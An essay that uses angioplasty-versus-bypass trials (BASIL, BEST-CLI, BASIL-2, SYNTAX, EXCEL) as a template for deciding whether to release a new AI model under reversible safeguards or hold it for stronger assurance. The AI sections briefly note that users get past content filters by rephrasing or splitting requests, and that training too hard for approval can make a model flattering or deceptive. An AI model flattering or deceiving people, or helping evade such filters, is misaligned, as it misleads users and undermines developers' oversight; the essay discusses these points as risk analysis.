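# Release an AI System Now or Hold It for Stronger Assurance: The Choice Between Angioplasty and Bypass as a Decision Template

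## The two medical treatments and the two ways to release an AI system

Angioplasty and bypass surgery are the two main procedures for restoring blood flow when an artery is narrowed or blocked. Angioplasty opens the artery from inside with a balloon, while bypass routes blood around the blockage through another vessel. Angioplasty is easier on the patient in the first weeks, but more patients need a second procedure later. Bypass is a major operation whose benefit tends to last longer. Doctors therefore consider how long a patient is likely to live, and some guidelines for leg arteries have used a life expectancy of two years as the cutoff for choosing between the procedures.

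A company that has trained a new AI system faces a similar choice. It can release the system soon, under limits it can tighten later, or hold it back while gathering stronger evidence about how it will behave. The medical comparison helps to organize the questions about release, but it is not evidence about AI. Below, the "quick option" means angioplasty, or early release under reversible measures, and the "durable option" means bypass, or holding a system until stronger assurance exists.

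### Blocked arteries and how doctors treat them

Arteries narrow when plaque, a deposit of fat, cells and calcium, builds up in their walls. In the heart, this can leave the muscle with too little blood during exertion, causing chest pain. If a plaque ruptures and a clot blocks the artery, the muscle it supplies begins to die, which is a heart attack. In the leg, the same disease first causes pain when walking. In its severe form, called chronic limb-threatening ischaemia, the foot hurts even at rest, wounds fail to heal, and the patient may lose the limb.

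Andreas Gruentzig performed the first coronary angioplasty in Zurich in 1977. In an angioplasty, the doctor punctures an artery at the wrist or groin and uses X-ray to guide a thin wire to the narrowed section of artery. The doctor then slides a balloon along the wire and inflates it to press the plaque against the artery wall, usually leaving a stent, a small mesh tube, to hold the artery open. The patient is normally awake. The procedure is called percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) in heart trials and endovascular treatment in leg trials.

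In a heart bypass, or coronary artery bypass grafting (CABG), the surgeon opens the breastbone, takes a length of vein from the leg or an artery from the chest wall, and sews it to the coronary artery beyond the narrowing. Usually, the heart is stopped and a machine circulates the blood. For a leg bypass, the surgeon runs a graft from a healthy artery above the blockage to one below it.

The early harm of bypass comes from the operation itself, which can cause bleeding, infection, kidney injury, and stroke if handling the aorta dislodges debris. This harm does not necessarily lead to extra deaths. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* (Kirov, Caldonazo and Doenst, 2024) cites Ontario records in which deaths within 30 days were similar after angioplasty and bypass, but strokes around the time of the procedure were more common after bypass.

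Angioplasty tends to fail later. Tissue can grow into the stent and narrow the artery again, so many stents now release a drug that slows the growth. Stents also carry a low but persistent risk of clotting, according to *Coronary artery bypass grafting with or without preoperative physiological stenosis assessment*, a Swedish registry study. A stent treats only one spot in an artery that may be diseased along much of its length.

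That last point underlies the main explanation for why bypass might protect for longer. Kirov and colleagues argue that most heart attacks start at plaques that were not restricting flow beforehand, so widening the tightest spot leaves most of the danger in place. A graft joins the artery beyond the diseased stretch, so blood can still arrive if a plaque upstream ruptures. They cite two trials in patients with weak hearts. In one, bypass added about 18 months of life over ten years compared with medicine alone; in the other, angioplasty did not improve survival. The argument is plausible, but its proponents are heart surgeons, and neither trial compared the two procedures directly.

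Bypass is the more durable treatment, but its grafts can also wear out, and it can cause problems later. *Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting Versus Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, a pooled analysis of trials, cites observational data in which up to 95% of grafts made from the chest-wall artery were still open after 15 years, and 86% of vein grafts after ten. Bypass can also speed up disease in the bypassed artery. *Pathophysiology of Coronary Collaterals* describes a study of arteries with only minor disease before surgery, in which narrowing progressed ten times as often in bypassed arteries as in comparable arteries without a bypass.

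### How to read a trial

In a randomised trial, investigators assign each patient a treatment at random, so the groups differ only by chance and by treatment. They then follow both groups and draw a survival curve for each, which shows the share of patients who have not yet had the event being studied at each point in time.

The steepness of the curve reflects the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among those who have not yet had it. If h(t) is the hazard at time t, the share still free of the event is

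S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

A hazard ratio divides one group's hazard by the other's. In NOBLE, a trial in patients with left main coronary artery disease, 28% of the angioplasty group and 19% of the bypass group had an event. The hazard ratio was 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.24 to 2.01. The formula gives nearly the same ratio, 1.56, since a 28% loss corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 0.33 and a 19% loss to 0.21.

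A single ratio works well when one treatment is worse by a steady factor throughout, but it can mislead when one treatment does its harm early and the other does it late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 1,000 patients, 30 die in the first month after bypass and 20 in each year after that, while 10 die in the first month after angioplasty and 25 in each year after that. After two years, angioplasty has led to fewer deaths, 60 against 70. After ten years, it has led to more, 260 against 230. The totals are equal at about four years, so doctors who relied on a trial that ended at two years would choose the wrong treatment for anyone who expected to live for ten.

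Many trials count a composite outcome, which is any one of several events. NOBLE's was death, heart attack, stroke or a repeat procedure. Combining events gives a trial enough of them to detect a difference, but a second angioplasty then counts the same as a death, and NOBLE showed no difference in survival. The definition of each component also matters. NOBLE excluded heart attacks around the time of the procedure. EXCEL, another left-main trial, included them, and a tenfold rise in a blood marker of muscle damage was enough alone to count as one. Kirov and colleagues attribute EXCEL's finding of no significant difference in death, stroke or heart attack combined at three years to this definition. Deaths from all causes, however, were three percentage points lower with bypass.

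EXCEL's investigators concluded that angioplasty was "non-inferior" to bypass, but in NOBLE it failed the non-inferiority test. In such a trial, the investigators decide in advance how much worse a treatment may be and still be acceptable. The treatment passes if even the unfavourable end of the confidence interval is within that margin. Passing therefore means that the treatment is probably not worse by more than the margin, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good.

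### What a developer can do quickly, and what takes longer

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers set by training, and whoever holds the weights controls the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes earlier work that ranks release options from fully closed to fully open, with gradual release, access through the developer's servers and downloadable weights in between. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke access.

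A *reversible measure* is a release that the developer can withdraw, or a limit or safeguard on a released system that the developer can tighten. The simplest is limited access. For example, Google at first gave its Gemini 4 Argon model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Filters and usage monitoring come next. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how OpenAI uses both for its GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier scans every conversation for material related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In two of the three models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity, pauses a suspicious answer midway and passes it to a separate model, which allows or withholds it. A user's behaviour can also trigger a review of their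 other conversations and lead to suspension.

As a last resort, a developer can withdraw a system it has released. In June 2026, Anthropic complied with a US government directive by taking two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after launching them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). This shows that a developer can switch off a hosted model within days, but not that switching it off undoes what users have already done with it.

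These measures are useful but imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence, rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse. Some attacks still get past them, and users can sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps, so the review suggests layering several safeguards. None of these safeguards is secure once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then keep, run and alter a copy. If the developer later discovers an unacceptable risk, nobody can recall the weights, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes responses elsewhere in the ecosystem as the only ones left.

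The slower work aims at *assurance*, which is evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in use, including in conditions nobody tested. This work has four main parts.

- Deeper testing looks for what a model can do and what it tends to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, and that realistic tests are often slow and costly.
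- Alignment training changes the model's own tendencies, for instance by rewarding answers that people judge helpful and harmless. Each round of it calls for another round of testing, and training too hard for human approval can make a model flattering or deceptive.
- Outside review brings in assessors who do not work for the developer. Assessors who see only a model's outputs miss risks, but deeper access raises security concerns, and the developer often chooses and pays the reviewer.
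- A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. It cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

Real release decisions combine the quick and slow options. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners while a US government centre evaluated it. OpenAI said it phased the release because "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". A *staged release* gives access to larger and larger groups, with a decision before each expansion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reproduces a statement from Google that the company's staged releases may begin with internal testing, then move to trusted outside testers and then to a small share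 of users.

"Holding" is also ambiguous, because developers hold back different things. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, gave the length of the pause as six weeks. But StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage of Amodei's essay that applies the six weeks to the start of training for the next model. Only the pause in release is a hold in the sense used here. Its stated purpose was to improve the classifiers, which are a reversible measure, so a hold can improve the tools for a quick release as well as the evidence for a confident one.

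### How far the two choices correspond

The table sets the parts of the medical decision beside their nearest counterparts and rates each match.

| Part | In medicine | In an AI release | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The person who has the disease and consents to treatment | Users and everyone else the system affects | Doubtful | Most of those at risk never consented, and the benefits may go to other people |
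| Disease | Narrowed arteries | A problem the system could help with, such as unrepaired software flaws | Loose | The same release can make the problem worse |
| Early harm | Stroke, bleeding or death around the procedure, mostly from bypass | Benefits lost during a hold; misuse soon after a release | Loose | A hold withholds help, whereas surgery injures directly |
| Late failure | The artery narrows again, a stent clots or a graft closes | Users defeat a safeguard, or harm appears only in wide use | Close | In both, the trouble can come after testing has ended |
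| Repeat procedure | A second angioplasty or a later bypass | Tighter filters, narrower access or withdrawal | Close | This holds for hosted models only; open weights allow no repeat |
| Life expectancy | How long the patient is likely to live | How long the system and its effects will last | Loose | Doctors have survival data; effects can outlast the system |
| Medical team | Cardiologists and surgeons who advise the patient | The developer, outside assessors and government | Doubtful | The developer profits from release and often makes the decision itself |

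The disease row matters most to anyone who regards holding as the safe default. A patient who waits for surgery still has the disease, and may have a heart attack on the waiting list. Likewise, a capable model can't fix anything while it is held. OpenAI makes this case for cybersecurity, where it wants defenders to have these capabilities so they can find weaknesses and develop patches. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the point more broadly, comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. How much harm a hold does depends on what else is available. If a rival already offers a similar tool, the public loses little by the delay, though the developer may lose a lot. If attackers would gain as much from the release as defenders, the public may lose nothing by waiting.

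A developer that wants to use the comparison has nine questions to answer, in this order:

1. What harm does each option do early, and what harm does it do late?
2. Does the slower option really last longer?
3. When does its total benefit overtake that of the quick option, and over what period should the consequences count?
4. Can the developer undo a quick release?
5. What would a longer hold establish that is not already known?
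6. How long is it worth waiting?
7. Can a release in stages secure most of both benefits?
8. Which late harms should the developer watch for, and what should make it stop?
9. Who decides, who bears the risk, and where does the comparison break down?

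## Setting out early and late harm: the leg-artery trials and the two-year rule

The first of the nine questions is what harm each option does early and late. For leg arteries, doctors answered it with a randomised trial, from which they drew the rule that patients likely to live more than two years should have bypass and most others should have angioplasty. The rule entered guidelines, but two newer trials then gave conflicting results. A developer can learn as much from how the rule was undermined as from the original list of harms.

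### The trial behind the rule

*Bypass versus angioplasty in severe ischaemia of the leg (BASIL)* (2005) reports a trial in which surgeons and radiologists at 27 UK hospitals randomly assigned 452 patients with severe leg ischaemia, 228 to bypass first and 224 to angioplasty first. Britain's National Health Service paid for the trial because doctors were shifting from surgery to angioplasty without controlled evidence to support the change. The main outcome was amputation-free survival, meaning the patient was alive and still had the treated leg.

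If angioplasty failed and the patient went on to have a bypass, the investigators still counted that patient in the angioplasty group. They were comparing strategies for which treatment to try first, including whatever repairs followed. A developer should likewise compare "release first" with "hold first", including any later repairs, rather than assume that either choice goes well.

In the short term, the angioplasty and bypass groups had similar amputation-free survival, but bypass caused more complications and cost about a third more. Walling reports in a summary for family doctors that far more bypass patients than angioplasty patients needed high-dependency or intensive care within a year.

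Bradbury, Adam and colleagues (2010), in *Bypass versus Angioplasty in Severe Ischaemia of the Leg (BASIL) trial*, then followed the patients for another two and a half years and found no significant difference in survival over the whole period. Average survival within the follow-up window was 4.48 years after bypass and 4.25 after angioplasty, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from about four months worse with bypass to more than nine months better. But the hazard of death was slightly higher after bypass for the first two years and clearly lower after that.

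| BASIL result | Bypass first | Angioplasty first |
|---|---|---|
| High-dependency care within a year | 23% | 7.4% |
| Intensive care within a year | 4% | 0.5% |
| Hazard of death up to two years, relative to angioplasty | 1.17 (0.83 to 1.65) | 1 |
| Hazard of death after two years, relative to angioplasty | 0.62 (0.43 to 0.90) | 1 |
| Dead at the end of follow-up | 53% | 59% |
| Alive after an amputation at the end of follow-up | 9% | 4% |

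Among patients who lived at least two years, those assigned to bypass lived 7.3 months longer over about the next three years than those assigned to angioplasty. They also lived 5.9 months longer without amputation, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Bradbury and colleagues concluded that bypass should normally come first for patients expected to live beyond two years, a group they estimated at 75% of the total. Most of the others would do better with angioplasty.

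### How much the result could support

The investigators introduced the two-year split in 2005, after they had looked at the survival curves and noticed a late advantage of bypass. They rightly fixed their plan for the final analysis before the new data came in. But that analysis included the earlier deaths, so they confirmed the split partly with the data it came from. When they examined what the new data added, the trend towards fewer deaths after bypass had continued, but the trend towards better amputation-free survival had not, because relatively more of the late amputations were in the bypass group.

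That result is surprising because the operation is meant to save legs. Bradbury and colleagues suggested that bypass patients may have had closer follow-up, or that bypass may have restored blood flow more completely and for longer, but they called this speculation.

Comparing only the survivors can also mislead, because randomisation makes the two groups alike only at the start. If surgery kills some of the frailest patients early, the bypass patients who remain will be fitter on average, and fewer of them will die later even if their grafts do nothing. Bradbury and colleagues thought this unlikely because adjusting for the patients' health at the start barely changed the result, though adjustment can only account for what doctors recorded. Still, the early excess of deaths after surgery was small, probably too small to explain all of the later gap.

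The more serious problem is that a doctor has to choose on the first day, without knowing who will be alive in two years. The investigators checked whether a score based on all the patients' starting characteristics identified those who gained more from one treatment. They found no sign that it did, either over the whole trial or before and after two years, though a trial of 452 patients could easily miss a moderate difference of this kind. Even so, BASIL showed a late benefit for patients who turned out to live two years, while the rule applies to patients who look likely to live that long.

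The trial also covered a narrow group, because doctors could enter a patient only if the surgeon and the radiologist both thought either treatment would do. In a six-month audit of the main centres, 236 patients needed a procedure and were fit for one, but the doctors considered only 70 of them suitable for the trial, and 48 joined it. Bradbury and colleagues reply, correctly, that every randomised trial needs this kind of uncertainty, but this requirement means the trial gave no direct evidence about patients like the other 166, for whom the doctors already preferred one treatment.

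### The rule in guidelines, and the problem of prediction

US guidelines adopted the threshold in 2011, advising angioplasty first for patients with a life expectancy of two years or less. In 2019, three international societies of vascular surgeons kept the two-year mark but made it only one of several considerations. Their joint guidelines classed a patient as an average surgical risk if doctors estimated the risk of death around the procedure at 5% or less and the chance of surviving two years at 50% or more. The guidelines favoured angioplasty for most high-risk patients. Average-risk patients were candidates for bypass, but the choice still depended on how badly the disease threatened the limb, where the blockages were, and whether the patient had a usable vein.

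The current US *Guideline for the Management of Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (Gornik, Aronow and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the first procedure by anatomy, available vein, other illnesses and the patient's preferences. Neither the recommendation nor its list of factors includes the earlier two-year cutoff, though frailty and a high operative risk may still favour angioplasty.

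One weakness of a life-expectancy rule is that doctors have to predict how long each patient will live. They know which groups are at greater risk, but predicting survival for one person is much harder. *Clinical Outcomes after Revascularization in Patients with Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischemia* (Kodama, 2025) describes a reanalysis of BASIL in which heart disease nearly tripled the hazard of death among patients treated by angioplasty. The BASIL investigators built a model to estimate a patient's chance of surviving two years. The 2019 guidelines strongly recommended making some such estimate but rated the supporting evidence as low quality.

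Even a fairly good forecast would send many patients to the wrong treatment. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 patients will live beyond two years, in line with the BASIL estimate, and that a doctor correctly identifies 70% (a made-up figure) of those who will live and 70% of those who will die. The doctor will expect 400 patients to die within two years, but 225 of them will live longer. Under the rule, all 225 would have angioplasty when they should have had bypass. The doctor would be right about 70% of all patients, while a colleague who predicted survival for everyone would be right about 75%.

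### BEST-CLI: an advantage that depended on the vein

The first of the newer trials, BEST-CLI, enrolled 1,830 patients with chronic limb-threatening ischaemia between 2014 and 2019. The investigators put 1,434 patients in one group because they had a good single length of great saphenous vein, the long vein on the inner side of the leg, to use as a graft. The other 396 would need another vein or a synthetic tube for a bypass. Within each group, the investigators randomly assigned patients to bypass or endovascular treatment, which by then included stents and drug-coated balloons as well as plain balloons.

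The main outcome was death or a major limb event, meaning an amputation above the ankle or a major repeat procedure. *Cost-Effectiveness of Endovascular vs Open Surgery for Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischemia* (Zafari, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that bypass cut this risk by about a third in the group with a good vein. In the group without one, the two treatments gave similar results.

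Most of the benefit of bypass came from avoiding repeat procedures. Zafari and colleagues estimated yearly rates for patients who had not yet had an event. The rate of major repeat procedures was 2.3 per 100 patients after bypass and 6.6 after angioplasty. The rates were closer for amputation (2.5 after bypass and 3.5 after angioplasty) and death (6.4 and 7.0). Patients in both groups reported a clearly better quality of life than before treatment. Some measures improved slightly more after angioplasty, but the difference was too small to matter clinically.

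Specialists in angioplasty objected that the trial had not tested their methods at their best. Endovascular treatment succeeded in 84% of the 923 patients who received it first, a lower rate than in some other recent studies. Kinlay, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Major Adverse Limb Events and Death After Successful Endovascular Revascularization*, therefore looked only at the 773 patients whose treatment succeeded. Almost half of them still died or had a major limb event during follow-up. Kidney failure and wounds at or above the ankle were associated with worse results, while drug-coated devices made no clear difference. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because doctors chose the devices to suit each patient.

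Zafari and colleagues used the trial data to simulate costs and survival for patients with a good vein. Over five years, bypass cost about $118,600 per patient and angioplasty $125,500. Average survival was 3.84 years with bypass and 3.78 with angioplasty, a difference of about three weeks. Bypass also gave slightly more quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the patient's health (2.53 against 2.48). Over ten years, bypass remained cheaper and its survival advantage grew to about two months, but half the patients in the trial had less than 2.7 years of follow-up, so the later part of that estimate comes from the model.

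On these averages, bypass gives better health at a lower cost, although the range of plausible values for each difference includes zero. Bypass was the better value in 93% of the simulations if a year of healthy life was worth $100,000. The share fell to 82% at $500,000, because putting a higher value on health makes the result depend more on the health gain, which is small and uncertain, and less on the saving.

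The order of early costs had also reversed since BASIL, the British trial, in which bypass cost more than angioplasty during the first year. In the US data, the first procedure and the following 30 days cost about $14,300 for bypass and $16,100 for angioplasty. The countries, payment systems and devices all differed, so a developer shouldn't assume that a quick option will be cheaper even at first.

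### BASIL-2: more deaths after the durable option

BASIL-2 compared bypass with angioplasty in patients whose blockages reached the arteries below the knee. In *Bypass versus angioplasty in severe ischaemia of the leg*, Popplewell, Davies and colleagues (2016) planned to enrol 600 patients. They required a life expectancy of only six months. Recruitment fell short, and the trial closed with 345 patients from 41 sites in the UK, Denmark and Sweden, according to the University of Birmingham's *Welcome to the BASIL-2 Webpage*. The investigators followed each patient for at least two years.

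This time angioplasty had better results. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that 63% of the bypass group died or had a major amputation, compared with 53% of the angioplasty group, a hazard ratio of 1.35. Deaths accounted for most of the difference, with 53% of the bypass group dying compared with 45% of the angioplasty group. The most common causes of death were heart, circulatory and lung problems.

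The timing of the deaths doesn't fit the idea that the operation killed these patients. In Vascular Specialist's *BASIL-2 points towards endovascular-first revascularization strategy in CLTI patients*, one of the presenters pointed out that deaths in the first 30 days did not differ significantly, while median survival did. *Plain versus drug balloon and stenting in severe ischaemia of the leg* (Bradbury, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra deaths as occurring throughout follow-up, not just in the early period when surgery is expected to be more dangerous.

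Median amputation-free survival in BASIL-2 was 3.8 years, so most of its patients belonged to the group that the rule would send to surgery, and the result can't be explained by supposing that they were about to die when they enrolled. The result is evidence against extending the rule below the knee, though it is not overwhelming, because the P value was 0.037 and the trial was little more than half its planned size. Nobody has established why the extra patients died.

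### Why the trials disagree

The location of the disease is the most obvious possible explanation. Meecham (2023) noted that about three quarters of the procedures in the original BASIL were confined to the arteries of the thigh and knee. In the two newer trials, 51% of the surgical group in BEST-CLI and 97% in BASIL-2 had a bypass to the tibial arteries, below the knee, according to Kinlay (2025) in *Revascularization for Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischemia*. These arteries are small, and long grafts to them may do worse.

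Data from BEST-CLI weaken that explanation. When Zafari and colleagues repeated their calculation for patients treated below the knee, bypass still did better on average, although the uncertainty range again included no difference. If location alone explained the conflict, angioplasty should have done better in those patients.

The operator's skill may matter too. Vascular surgeons performed 73% of the endovascular procedures in BEST-CLI, whereas interventional radiologists, who specialise in working through catheters, performed 84% of those in BASIL-2. Kinlay suggests that each kind of specialist may get better results with the procedure they know best. The trials cannot test this because patients were not randomly assigned to operators.

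The trials also differed in their main outcome, which included major repeat procedures in BEST-CLI but not in BASIL-2. Frequent repeats could therefore count against angioplasty in BEST-CLI, as in NOBLE, even if patients lived just as long. Kinlay notes that neither trial reported the other's main outcome. He also finds that differences in length of follow-up, and in how many patients had ulcers or gangrene, may explain most of the variation in death and amputation rates between the trials. These differences help explain why one trial had more deaths than the other, but not why bypass did better in one and worse in the other.

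Chance could also have contributed, particularly in BASIL-2. A specialist told Vascular Disease Management (2025) that the trial was too small to settle what happened to patients' legs, and that it was not comparable with BEST-CLI.

Techniques had changed since the original trial, too. Only nine BASIL patients received a stent, whereas in BEST-CLI just 16% of the successful endovascular treatments used plain balloons alone. But there is only weak evidence that better devices made angioplasty last longer and so overturned the rule. In BASIL-3, a randomised trial in thigh and knee arteries, Bradbury and colleagues found no significant benefit from drug-coated devices. And BEST-CLI, which used many of the newer devices, favoured bypass.

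Results can also vary with the population. Kodama warns against applying the Western trials directly in Japan, where 57% of one group of registry patients had kidney failure. In BEST-CLI's good-vein group, 28% had chronic kidney disease of any degree. The Japanese registry found similar amputation-free survival after three years with either treatment. A further analysis suggested surgery for patients with severe limb disease and angioplasty for those in poor general health. Registries can't separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons doctors chose it, but recent guidelines divide patients in a similar way.

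### Making the list for a release

Take a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A developer's first list might look like this:

| Option | Early harm | Late harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, under reversible measures | Attackers misuse the model before the developer notices | Ways around the safeguards spread, and tools built with the model remain after a withdrawal |
| Hold for stronger assurance | Defenders go without the model, and flaws it could have found stay open | The test results go out of date as attackers' methods and users' tools change |

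Beside each entry, the developer should write down who would suffer the harm, when, and which systems the evidence comes from. The two-year rule went wrong on the last point because its evidence came from patients with mostly thigh disease, treated largely with plain balloons, and did not carry over reliably to other arteries and newer techniques. Evidence about AI releases can become outdated in the same way. For example, a record of how often users defeated simple text filters would be a poor guide to how well the internal monitoring in some of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models will hold. A rule such as "hold any system we expect to keep in service for more than a year" would have the same weakness, and it would also depend on a forecast the developer may not be able to make.

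Records of past releases can also mislead if they leave out systems that were withdrawn. Suppose a developer compares the systems it released quickly with those it held, but counts only the ones still in service after a year. It will already have withdrawn the quick releases that went worst, so quick release will look safer than it was. The developer can avoid this by counting every system from the day of the decision, under the option first chosen, including those that ended early. The BASIL investigators counted patients this way in their main comparison.

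BEST-CLI suggests that the list should also include what the durable option needs in order to work. Surgeons got better results from bypass when they had a good vein. A developer that holds a system needs tests that can reveal the harm it fears, and people able to run them. Without those, the hold may cause early harm and give little lasting protection. In BASIL-2, the two groups had similar death rates at 30 days but different ones later. Likewise, a first month without apparent harm after a release is evidence about early harm only, and the developer should leave the late column open.

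## Checking that the slower option lasts longer: the heart-artery trials

A developer that holds a system back accepts an early disadvantage for a lasting benefit, so it needs some reason to think the benefit will last in its own case. This needs checking because the long-term results in the heart trials differed between groups of patients. Among those with disease in all three main coronary arteries, fewer had died ten years after bypass than ten years after angioplasty. Among those with left main disease, death rates were about the same, though angioplasty patients still tended to have more heart attacks and repeat procedures. The evidence also took so long to gather that the stents used in one major trial were no longer available when its ten-year results came out.

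### SYNTAX: different results for different arteries

SYNTAX enrolled 1,800 patients at 85 hospitals in Europe and North America between 2005 and 2007. Patients had either narrowings in all three main coronary arteries (three-vessel disease) or disease of the left main artery, the short trunk that feeds two of them. Surgeons and cardiologists at each hospital had to agree that either treatment would suit the patient. The investigators then randomly assigned 897 patients to bypass and 903 to angioplasty with an early type of drug-releasing stent.

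Bypass had better results from the first year, mainly because fewer patients needed a second procedure. *10 Years of SYNTAX* (Serruys, Revaiah and colleagues, 2023) reports that by five years, 26.9% of the bypass group and 37.3% of the angioplasty group had died or had a stroke, heart attack or repeat procedure. The death rates alone were closer, at 11.4% for bypass and 13.9% for angioplasty, and that difference could have been due to chance.

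The investigators later traced 94% of the patients to find out who was alive after ten years. Thuijs, Kappetein and colleagues (2019), in *Percutaneous coronary intervention versus coronary artery bypass grafting*, reported these death rates:

| SYNTAX patients | Dead at ten years, angioplasty | Dead at ten years, bypass | Hazard ratio, angioplasty against bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 24% | 1.19 (0.99 to 1.43) |
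| Three-vessel disease | 28% | 21% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.81) |
| Left main disease | 27% | 28% | 0.92 (0.69 to 1.22) |

Over ten years, bypass prevented about seven deaths per 100 patients with three-vessel disease but none among patients with left main disease. The overall result would therefore have misled doctors treating either kind of patient.

Results for part of a trial deserve suspicion, because investigators who divide patients in enough ways will find a difference somewhere. Here the investigators had planned the comparison in advance and set a stricter threshold for it, a P value of 0.025, which the result only just met (0.023). Other trials support the three-vessel finding. *Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting Versus Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease* (Chew, Koh and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials with 7,181 patients and found a 28% higher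 hazard of death over ten years after angioplasty than after bypass. The difference grew with the SYNTAX score, which grades the complexity of the disease by the number, position and difficulty of the narrowings. There was no clear difference in patients with low scores, but the hazard was 86% higher after angioplasty in those with high scores. However, the SYNTAX trial was one of the six, and three of the others used older stents that released no drug.

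One likely reason for the pattern is that surgeons can more often restore flow to every diseased artery. In SYNTAX, the hazard of death was more than three times as high for angioplasty patients left with a lot of untreated disease as for those whose doctors had treated all of it. Some of that difference probably reflects how ill the patients were to begin with, since the most diseased arteries are the hardest to treat.

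### Diabetes and an advantage that may fade

Diabetes tends to make artery disease more widespread, which should favour bypass. The FREEDOM trial tested this in 1,900 patients with diabetes and disease in several coronary arteries. After a median of seven and a half years, significantly fewer patients had died after bypass than after angioplasty.

SYNTAX included 452 patients with diabetes, and their death rates at ten years did not differ significantly between the treatments. Among those who also had three-vessel disease, more died after angioplasty than after bypass in the first five years. In the next five, slightly more died after bypass, though that reversal could be due to chance.

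Thuijs and colleagues suggest several explanations for the conflict with FREEDOM. The SYNTAX group was much smaller, and it included patients with left main disease, for whom bypass had no survival advantage. SYNTAX also followed patients longer, and the survival curves of its diabetic patients moved closer together after seven or eight years. If the last explanation is right, FREEDOM measured the advantage of bypass while it was still large. FREEDOM remains the stronger evidence for patients with diabetes, but it doesn't show that the advantage lasts indefinitely.

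### EXCEL: early advantage, later deaths

Angioplasty had failed its overall test in SYNTAX, so the investigators could not formally claim that it was good enough for left main disease alone. They designed EXCEL to test whether it was. Between 2010 and 2014 they enrolled 1,905 patients with left main disease of low or moderate complexity and treated half with newer stents. Abbott, which makes the stents, paid for the trial. The main outcome was death, stroke or heart attack within three years.

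At first, angioplasty patients had fewer strokes than bypass patients and, by the trial's definition, fewer heart attacks around the procedure. After three years the two groups had similar rates of the main outcome, and the investigators reported in 2016 that angioplasty was non-inferior to bypass.

The death rates then diverged. At four years, 10.3% of the angioplasty group and 7.4% of the bypass group had died. At five years the figures were 13% and 10%, a difference of 3.1 percentage points with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.1.

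The Hospitalist's *Is the tide turning on the 'grubby' affair of EXCEL and the European guidelines?* describes a report that the independent committee monitoring patients' safety received in March 2016, which showed the gap in deaths widening after three years. The committee wanted doctors to know, because European societies were rewriting their guidelines. But the investigators published only the first three years of data for each patient, although they had followed some for more than five. In 2017 they declined the committee's request for an updated analysis, saying the trial was too small to compare deaths. They presented the four-year figures in September 2018, three weeks after the new European guidelines came out.

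In a written defence, the EXCEL leadership (2019) pointed out that the committee had let the trial continue unchanged each time it met. They argued that the extra deaths were probably due to chance. Death from any cause was one of about 35 secondary outcomes, and with that many comparisons a few will look significant by accident. Most of the extra deaths were from cancer and infection, years after treatment, and nobody had a good explanation for why bypass would prevent them. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease were similar in the two groups.

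The statistical point is fair. The argument from causes of death is weaker, because a committee has to judge each cause of death from medical records, and the investigators acknowledged in their five-year paper that the cause can be ambiguous. If the trial was too small to establish a difference in deaths, it also couldn't rule one out.

### How the definition of a heart attack changed the winner

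The other dispute was over how EXCEL counted heart attacks. Any procedure on the heart damages some muscle, so investigators have to decide how much damage amounts to a heart attack. EXCEL used the same threshold for both procedures, a tenfold rise in a blood protein called CK-MB. The more widely used "universal definition" sets lower thresholds, which differ for angioplasty and bypass, but it also requires other evidence, such as changes on an electrocardiogram or a scan.

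The EXCEL leadership avoided that requirement because the universal definition could miss heart attacks in the bypass group. After bypass, bandages get in the way of the electrocardiogram, the wound and painkillers make chest pain hard to interpret, and doctors almost never scan the heart. David Taggart, the Oxford surgeon who chaired the trial's surgical committee, objected that using the same CK-MB threshold for both procedures would make bypass look worse. He argued that surgeons handle the heart more, so CK-MB rises further after bypass even when the patient has had no real heart attack. Both biases are plausible, and they run in opposite directions.

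Taggart took his name off the five-year paper. According to the EXCEL leadership, he also claimed that the investigators had changed the definition during the trial, and later withdrew that claim.

The investigators had also planned to report results under the universal definition, but left them out of the main papers. In 2019 the BBC obtained unpublished data in which angioplasty patients had 80% more heart attacks under that definition (*Surgeons withdraw support for heart disease advice*). The lead investigators called the figures fake and said they couldn't apply the definition properly because few hospitals had measured troponin, the preferred protein marker. The editorial *New Revelations Ignite the EXCEL Affair and Expose the Distortion of Science* replied that the definition allows CK-MB when troponin is missing. The investigators eventually published an analysis using CK-MB, which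 favoured bypass.

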